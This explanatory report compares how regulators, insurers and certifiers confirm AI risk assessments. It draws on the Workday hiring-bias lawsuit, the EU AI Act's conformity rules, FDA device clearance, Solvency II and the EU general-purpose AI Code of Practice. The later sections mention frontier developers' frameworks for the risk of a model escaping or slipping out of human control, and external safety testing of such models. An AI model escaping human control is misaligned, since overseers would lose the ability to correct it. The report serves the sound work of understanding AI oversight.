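# External validation of AI risk assessments: regulatory approval, insurer acceptance and third-party certification compared

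## What an AI risk assessment claims, and who can confirm it

A risk-assessment framework is a written method that organisations use to identify what could go wrong with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, estimate how likely and how serious each event would be, and decide whether to go ahead with building, selling or using it. A team applies the framework to a particular system to produce a risk assessment, and often concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the team usually works for the organisation that wants to go ahead, a buyer, court or government official who reads the conclusion will want to know who else has checked it.

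External assurance is any confirmation of a claim by a party other than the one that made it. Organisations seek it for AI risk by three main routes. A regulator can allow a product or accept a method under a stated law, sometimes after a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether the product meets stated requirements. An insurer can agree to cover losses from an AI system after underwriting, the process of deciding whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. A certification body can state in writing that an organisation, product or person meets a named standard. Another route is the independent audit, in which an outside examiner compares claims or practices with stated criteria and writes a report, with or without a certificate.

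### Four things an outsider might examine

A lawsuit over software that screens job applicants shows how much an outside assessment depends on what the assessor examined. Workday, an American company, sells human-resources software to employers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes one feature that measures how closely an applicant's skills match a job, another that helps employers review candidates, and a third that suggests people for open jobs. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. He and other applicants allege that the tools are more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over forty. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said that the tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring. No court has yet decided who is right.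 Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November 2026 and that a hearing was due in March on whether the wider case can proceed as a class action.

Employers seeking reassurance about these tools could read Workday's "AI Fact Sheet", in which the company says it tests for bias. Workday (2025) also announced two outside confirmations in June 2025. The assessment firm Schellman had certified the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and another firm, Coalfire, had attested that it followed the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both concerned the company's governance programme, and Workday describes the ISO credential as relating to its "overall Responsible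 AI governance program". Neither announcement includes a finding on whether the screening features treat older and younger applicants alike.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that sets this field's vocabulary, defines the "object" of an assessment as whatever the requirements apply to. It may be a product, a process, a claim, a person or a whole organisation. Four objects matter for AI risk.

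| Object | In the hiring example | What an examiner could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The written procedure for estimating the risk that the tool disadvantages older applicants | The procedure suits that risk |
| One application of the method | The completed assessment of one version of the tool, with its test results | The team followed the procedure and reported the results correctly |
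| The organisation | The vendor's policies, roles, training and records | The vendor has the management arrangements that a standard requires |
| The AI system | The tool as a given employer has set it up, and the rankings it produces | Equally qualified applicants of different ages receive similar rankings |

A good result for one object does not carry over to the others. A team can apply a sound method carelessly, for instance by testing on data with hardly any applicants over sixty, or follow a poor method carefully and report the wrong quantity accurately. A vendor with a full set of committees and policies can still release a tool that disadvantages older people, and a small firm can avoid doing so without any paperwork. A clean test of the tool would not prove that the method behind it was good, since the next version might fail. In the Workday case, a ruling for either side would not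 by itself show whether Schellman was right to certify the company.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means examining a part or a simplified version of something and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They are mostly concerned with the reverse of the hiring example. They study companies at the leading edge of AI development, where evaluators tend to test a model in isolation and readers infer that the company has its risks under control.

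Assessing a product also does not show how it behaves in use. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to the Financial Stability Board, argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular configured deployment is under proper control. AIUC has a commercial interest in more assessment, but the argument does not depend on that interest. According to Infobae, Workday made a similar argument in its own defence in November, telling the court that each customer configures and uses the platform differently, so the applicants are not in comparable situations. If that is correct, a bias test that the vendor runs on its own set-up does not establish how the tool behaves at any particular employer.

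### Self-assessment, customers and independent parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the assessor is the object's provider or the organisation that is itself the object. An assessment is still first-party if the provider hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when an employer tests a screening tool before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

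The standard lists regulators that protect consumers and the public among its examples of second parties, because they represent users. A regulator is therefore not a "third party" in the standard's terms, even though it is an outsider. An insurer would seem to qualify as a third party, since it neither makes nor uses the tool, though it has a financial stake in the result.

Banks and other financial firms refer to first, second and third "lines", which are different from first, second and third parties. AIUC describes the first line as the team that owns the deployment, the second as a separate function that challenges that team's work, and the third as internal audit. All three are inside the institution, so a bank's "third-line" review of its own system is still a first-party activity under the ISO/IEC definitions, however separate the reviewers are from the developers.

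Workday's bias testing is also self-assessment, and the lawsuit shows how little outsiders may learn from it. On 29 May 2026, as Maatman and colleagues report, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the applicants' request to make Workday hand over its test data. Workday had said that its lawyers curated the data and that the tests were for legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. The applicants argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising the tests in its Fact Sheet, but the judge held that mentioning the tests' existence outside the litigation did not waive it. The ruling implies nothing about the tests' quality or results, which readers of the Fact Sheet must take on trust.

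### Verification and validation

An outsider with access to the work can verify a risk assessment, which means checking whether the team did what it says it did. Validating the assessment means checking whether the method measures the risk the team says it measures.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for British government departments, asks teams to rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means 50–80%, and 5 means above 80%. Suppose a department buys a screening tool and considers the risk that it ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. The team judges this unlikely (2) but serious (4), which gives a score of 8 out of 25. The team compares the score with the department's risk appetite, the amount of risk the department has decided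 to tolerate, and goes ahead.

This assessment is fairly easy to verify. A checker can look for the risk in the register, see who scored it and on what evidence, repeat the multiplication, and check the score against the department's stated risk appetite.

Validation is much harder. If the likelihood levels mean what they appear to mean, between 5 and 20 out of 100 risks at level 2 should occur. A single tool cannot test that, because a 10% probability is compatible with its one risk either occurring or not. A validator would need a long record of scored risks and their outcomes. The toolkit acknowledges that historical data are lacking for AI, and recommends that teams combine the data they have with model testing, expert judgement and trials. The likelihood table also gives no time period for its probabilities, and a 10% chance per month is very different from a 10% chance over the life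 of the system.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can also give very different risks the same score. A catastrophe with a probability under 5% scores 5 (1 × 5), and so does a negligible nuisance that is almost certain to happen (5 × 1). Two departments could follow the instructions perfectly and treat these risks alike, and a verifier would pass both departments. A validator would have to judge whether the risks deserve the same treatment, which depends on what the department wants the score for.

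The formal definitions of verification and validation are weaker than the everyday ones. ISO/IEC define verification as confirmation of "truthfulness", applied to past events or results already obtained, and validation as confirmation of "plausibility" for a specific intended use, applied to claims about the future. A risk assessment is largely a claim about the future. Under these definitions, an outsider can verify the tests and arithmetic behind it but can only find the forecast itself plausible for a stated purpose. Even that finding soon goes out of date because, according to the toolkit, AI systems keep changing and there is no "final version" to validate against.

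Brundage and colleagues divide the field differently. They use "verification" in much the same way, to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, but pair it with "evaluation", which covers any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it.

### Approval, certification and accreditation

After an examination and a decision on its result, someone may issue a statement that the object has met the specified requirements. ISO/IEC call this attestation. Its more specific name depends on who issues the statement and what it is about.

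A declaration is an attestation by the first party, about itself or its own product. Certification is an attestation by a third party. Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, in which an accreditation body confirms that an assessor (a certification body, laboratory or inspector) is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For example, an accredited firm can issue a certificate to a software vendor. The standard has no special word for an attestation by a second party, such as a customer.

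Electropedia's *approval* (2013) defines approval as permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions, a definition taken from the 2004 edition of the same ISO/IEC vocabulary. An authority may give this permission because the product meets certain requirements, or merely because the applicant has completed certain procedures. Either way, the product is called "approved". A certificate, by contrast, is a finding, and it gives permission only if a law or contract attaches that effect to it.

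Companies use these words loosely. In its press release, Workday calls its ISO certificate and NIST attestation "accreditations", which in the standard's terms would make Workday an assessor. Dayforce (2026), another human-resources software vendor, announced the same two credentials as "independent validations". Neither company necessarily meant to mislead. But a reader who takes "validation" literally would think someone had confirmed that a risk method works, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages AI.

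### Five questions to ask of any outside confirmation

Because the label is a poor guide, it is better to ask the same five questions about every confirmation, whether it comes from a regulator, an insurer or a third-party certifier.

1. What did the outsider examine? The answer should identify the object, the version and the configuration. ISO/IEC use "scope of attestation" for the range of objects or characteristics that a statement covers. It should also carry a date, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a conclusion about an AI system that was accurate when the auditors reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. AIUC recommends that the conclusion list the changes that would require a fresh look.

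2. Against what criterion? A requirement can be as general as "the company has a process for identifying AI risks" or as specific as "the tool advances qualified applicants over forty at about the same rate as younger ones". Only a criterion like the latter bears directly on Mobley's complaint. It matters, too, who chose it. Under the ISO/IEC definition the requirements exist before an audit begins. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria, so that they do more than endorse an approach which the company selected.

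3. With what access? An examiner may have seen only public documents, or may have had internal records, staff interviews and the system itself. Sometimes no single party holds what is needed. Judge Beeler also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, while some of the third parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed answered that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. She did order the company to produce documents from its own equal-employment reporting, since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. An auditor of a screening tool could run into the same division: the vendor has the software and the employers have the outcomes.

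4. Who did the work, and who paid? Independence, for ISO/IEC, is freedom from another party's control or authority, and an assessor can have that while depending on the client for its fees. Workday presumably paid for its two assessments, which it describes as evaluations that it underwent voluntarily, and its press release includes praise from both assessors, with Schellman's representative describing the firm as a "trusted partner". That is common in such announcements and does not show that either assessment was lax. It does give a buyer a reason to ask about the terms. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

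5. What happens if the confirmation is wrong? A certification body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but the certificate does not, of itself, provide any contractual or other legal guarantee. An insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claims that its policy covers. An auditor's exposure depends on the contract and on the law that applies. The decision to use the system usually stays where it was: in AIUC's account of financial firms, the institution, and not the assessor or the tool's provider, decides whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite. An employer that relies on someone else's pass should therefore find out, before it switches the tool on, which losses that other party has actually agreed to bear.

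## Getting a regulator's decision

The European Union's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the system's maker does this assessment itself. Public authorities and the bodies they designate decide only on certain uses and products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale, mainly by comparing them with devices already on the market. These decisions all concern products, but regulators occasionally approve a risk method as well. The clearest example comes from insurance supervision.

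### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component in a product that existing EU law covers, such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or it can serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. A screening tool like Workday's would fall under employment if a company sold it to employers in the EU. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

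The product route narrowed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, the provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times would not.

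Article 6 also lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores job applicants is unlikely to qualify. The provider must write down its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to confirm the reasoning before the system goes on sale. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption therefore skips all the later steps. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reported that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026.

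### What the provider has to prepare

Article 9 requires a risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also estimate how serious the risks are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and add any risks revealed by data collected after sale. To address these risks, the provider must eliminate them through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

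After these measures, the provider must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, but it requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. Suppose a provider tests its screening tool on 1,000 qualified applicants under forty and 1,000 over forty, and the tool advances 400 of the younger group and 340 of the older. The older group's rate is 85% of the younger group's. The tool fails if the provider had required 90%, and passes if it had required 80%, the ratio that US employment regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. An assessor can easily check that the provider met its own threshold, but Article 9 does not settle whether that threshold was reasonable, which is a question of validation.

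The provider records all this in a technical file. Annex IV lists what the file must contain. The file states the system's intended purpose and version. It explains how the provider built and tested the system, what data it used, how humans can oversee the system and why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. It also describes the risk-management system and lists the standards the provider applied. The provider must complete the file before sale, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for controlling design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reporting.

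Many guides to the AI Act still describe the 2024 version, so anyone preparing a file should work from the amended law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every insertion and deletion.

### Who checks the work

Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
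|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, all other uses, including hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
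| Annex I, Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains | The authority or body named in the sector's own law | When that law takes up the AI requirements |

Annex VI briefly describes the provider's own assessment, which is called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks its technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party assessment and the resulting statement a declaration. When an EU employer buys a screening tool in 2028, the tool's assessment can therefore be legally complete even if no one outside the provider has read it.

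Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical file. Notified bodies are organisations designated by a member state, usually private testing or certification companies. The provider chooses which one to approach but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The notified body assesses the quality management system first and later returns for periodic audits. When examining the technical file, it can obtain the training, validation and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are not good enough. If every other reasonable means fails to settle whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

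If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I product. The body can renew it after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it before it expires. The provider has to report planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. Certification doesn't rule out fraud. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone while a notified body certified its quality system.

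In a few cases a public authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. The market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) assesses biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The recitals of the Omnibus also make the Commission responsible for pre-market assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, if they need a third-party assessment. The systems under the AI Office's supervision are mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

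Annex I products are assessed against the AI requirements as part of the procedure already set by the product's law, which does not always involve a third party. A product counts as high-risk only if its law requires third-party assessment, but the European Parliament and Council note in the recitals that some of those laws let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead. The manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

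Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which indicates that the product meets the applicable EU rules. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell whether the provider assessed the system alone. Providers of Annex III systems also register them in the EU database before sale, but registration does not involve a safety review. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and the entries for law enforcement and migration systems are not public.

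A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified and described in the technical file at the first assessment.

### How far the standards and notified bodies have got

A provider can meet the Act's requirements in any way that works, but it can demonstrate compliance much more easily by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives providers a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. Providers still have to comply with the law, though an authority that doubts their compliance has to show where they fall short.

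European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025, and that they missed both this deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If a draft gets a positive result when the bodies send it out for comment, it can skip the final vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore come into use with known objections unresolved.

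One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286 on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) specifies that the presumption covers Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to have the right management procedures, but not a fair or accurate system. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard in Workday's certificate, creates no presumption under the Act.

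The standard most relevant to risk assessment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is still a draft and went out for comment in May 2026. A draft on logging, the automatic records an AI system keeps of its operation, reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after publication the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before citing it. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the logging standard would be usable around the end of August 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply.

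The Luxembourg government's quality portal, Portail Qualité, credits the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI with 18 published standards and 35 in development. These counts can mislead, because the published documents it names include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, neither of which gives a provider a presumption of conformity. There are also complaints about how the standards are drafted. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

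The shortage of standards matters most for biometrics. A provider of a biometric system can use internal control only if it has applied standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data and accuracy. Only the quality-management standard is in place, and there are no common specifications to use instead, so every such provider would need a notified body if the rules applied today.

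Notified bodies also face delays. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate them. The non-profit Future of Life Institute keeps a country-by-country overview of the authorities appointed so far, which it still described as a work in progress in June 2026. The Omnibus aims to speed up designation by letting a body apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices. It also lets bodies already notified under a product law assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply, so a manufacturer planning to certify in spring 2028 should ask whether its notified body has applied for full designation.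 The Commission's NANDO database shows which bodies are designated and under which law.

These delays are the main reason for the new dates. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. It also describes a transitional rule that buyers could easily overlook. A system on the market before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have their own rule. A screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore lawfully stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment.

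### How the FDA clears an AI medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, with some exceptions. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into the middle class, and the usual route to market is a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The maker picks a "predicate", a device already lawfully on the US market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The submission contains the proposed labelling, a description of the device, a comparison with the predicate, and documentation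 of the software and its cybersecurity, including a hazard analysis. It also reports performance tests, which for an image-reading tool usually means running the software on images whose correct reading is known. Some submissions include a clinical study, but many do not. If the FDA agrees, it sends a letter finding the device substantially equivalent, and the maker can sell it. This is usually called "clearance".

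A new kind of device has no predicate, so the FDA has another route, called De Novo, for those of low or moderate risk. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, came to market this way in April 2018. In a study of 900 patients, it detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and gave a correct negative result to 89.5% of those without. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 had more than mild disease, the software would find about 175 of the 200, miss 25, and send 84 other people to a specialist unnecessarily. The FDA accepted error rates like these because the software would make screening available in ordinary doctors' offices. In 2020 it cleared a competing product, EyeArt, based partly on a comparison with IDx-DR as the predicate.

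Clearance applies to the device as submitted. If the maker later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file again, which is awkward for software that its developers want to retrain every few months. Congress dealt with this in 2022 by allowing a predetermined change control plan. The maker files the plan with its submission, and the FDA reviews the two together. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

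- a description of the specific changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of camera
- a protocol for making each change, with the data, the tests and the results the new version must achieve before release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. This permission doesn't cover changes outside the plan or updates that fail the plan's tests. If another company wants to use the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version updated under the plan.

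This comes closer to approving a method than clearance alone does. The FDA has agreed in advance to a procedure for deciding whether future versions are good enough. But the agreement covers only one device and a listed set of changes, so the maker could not present it as approval of its general approach to risk.

US rules also restrict what a company can say about clearance. Under section 807.97 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Any statement implying that compliance with the notification rules amounts to official approval is misleading and makes the device "misbranded", which is unlawful. A company can therefore call a 510(k) device "FDA-cleared" but not "FDA-approved". The FDA reserves approval for the premarket approval route, which covers the highest-risk class and requires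 scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

### When regulators approve a method

Insurance has the closest thing to official approval of a risk-assessment framework. Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' finances, requires each insurer to hold enough capital that its chance of losing more than that amount over the next year is at most 0.5%. Most insurers calculate the amount with a standard formula. To use its own internal model instead, an insurer must first get its supervisor's approval.

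To get approval, an insurer must show that its managers use the model to run the business and that it wasn't built only for the supervisor. The data must be accurate, complete and appropriate, and the insurer has to justify its statistical methods and assumptions. At least once a year, it must compare the sources of profit and loss identified by the model with its actual profits and losses. It must also validate the model regularly and document it in enough detail for an outsider to follow. The supervisor has six months to decide on a complete application. It also approves the insurer's policy for changing the model, under which only major changes need fresh approval. If the model later stops meeting the requirements, the supervisor can order the insurer to return to the standard formula.

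Even so, experience can confirm such a model only slowly. If the model is right, the chance of ten years without a loss above the required capital is 0.995^10, or about 95%. If the model is badly wrong and the true annual chance of such a loss is 2%, the chance of ten years without one is still about 82%. That record is therefore only about 1.16 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Supervisors look at data, assumptions and day-to-day use because the capital figure is so hard to test. A company that estimates the chance of a rare AI disaster has even less experience to draw on.

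The approval also allows only one insurer (or one group, for a group model) to use one model to calculate one capital requirement. It is not a finding that the insurer will survive the year, and another insurer cannot rely on it to use the same model.

Regulators have accepted a medical research tool that does rely on AI. AIM-NASH, made by the American company PathAI, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued an opinion qualifying the tool for this use, after considering evidence that its readings varied less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. The FDA qualified it in December 2025. Drug companies can now use it for the qualified purpose in MASH trials without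 justifying it again each time.

"Qualified" means accepted for a stated context of use. AIM-NASH assists a pathologist, who reviews the score and can reject it. The qualification does not allow a hospital to diagnose patients with the tool, and it does not cover other liver diseases. The EMA's opinion concerns a locked model, so a significant change to the model could require going back to the agency. AIM-NASH measures disease in a tissue sample, so neither agency was asked to judge a method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release.

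The AI Act has no equivalent of internal-model approval for a company's own AI risk framework. The nearest is a notified body's assessment of a provider's quality management system, which includes its risk-management procedures, but the resulting certificate is tied to the AI systems the body examined. If the Commission cites the draft risk-management standard in the Official Journal, it will have accepted a general method. A company that follows the standard could then claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, but the Commission would not have approved the company's own version of the method or the numbers it produced.

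### What permission leaves open

A favourable decision means that a company may lawfully sell or use a particular version for a particular purpose under a particular law. Selling without a required decision can lead to fines or withdrawal from the market. A buyer should ask for the certificate or the FDA's letter and compare the version and intended use with what it plans to install. A retinal tool that the FDA authorised for adults with diabetes is not authorised for children, and clearance of one product does not cover the vendor's others. Self-assessed systems in the EU have no regulator's decision, but the buyer can request the declaration of conformity and any test results the provider is willing to share.

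Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a market surveillance authority finds that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the provider to deal with the risk even if the system meets every requirement of the Act. The provider must then correct every affected system it has sold in the EU.

A regulator's permission does not generally protect a company from being sued, though US law makes an exception. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review had looked more at equivalence than at safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred many state-law claims over a device that had gone through full premarket approval, because the FDA had examined that device's safety and fixed its design. The more thorough review therefore gave the manufacturer more protection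 from patients' claims. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by pointing to legal requirements only if complying with them caused the defect, so a valid certificate will not be enough by itself.

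## Filing a safety framework with a government

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their own frameworks for assessing the risk of events like an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping human control. In the EU they give these frameworks to a regulator, and in California they publish them. Neither the EU nor California requires an official to approve a framework before the company releases a model.

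One reason is that the frameworks came before the laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and legislators then based rules on what these companies were already doing. Officials also have no standard to approve the frameworks against, because no law sets an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurance supervisor, by contrast, can approve an insurer's internal model because Solvency II specifies the quantity the model must estimate.

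### What a developer gives the EU's AI Office

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them, but the Act gives little detail on how. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* from July 2025, whose part on safety and security is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

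A company that signs the Code writes a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes the protections it would need at each tier and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company chooses the tiers and the limit of acceptable risk itself but must justify them.

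The company must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The Code calls a finished framework "confirmed", which its glossary defines only as having received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures. In practice, these are the company's own procedures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

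The second document is a Model Report, which applies the framework to one model. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and what conditions would invalidate this reasoning. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can see some of the model's behaviour. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results.

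The company may release the model only if it has itself judged the risks acceptable. It does not have to wait for a reply from the AI Office, so the lack of a reply by release day does not mean the Office has accepted or rejected the company's assessment. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months. The public may see much less, because the Code requires the company to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

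### When outside evaluators have to take part

The Code requires qualified external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. The external evaluators must know the risk, have experience of testing models, and have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests.

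A company can do without external evaluators in two cases. One is when it looks for them early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the lack of evaluators does not by itself stop the release.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model does not need to have passed an external test. It can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, or one for which the AI Office has received a Model Report, provided that the company knows it well and has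 no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For example, a company that launched a model in May 2025 with no external testing could release a cheaper, slightly less capable one in 2027, also without external testing, by comparing it with the first. The company must justify the comparison in the Model Report, and the AI Office can dispute it.

### What signing changes, and what the Commission can do

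The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act, and promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. But unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can accurately claim that it follows the Code, but not that the Commission has approved its way of managing risk.

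The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight leading developers, four of which (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them.

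Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models. Its powers come from the AI Act, so they cover signatories and non-signatories alike:

- It can demand the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Article 91).
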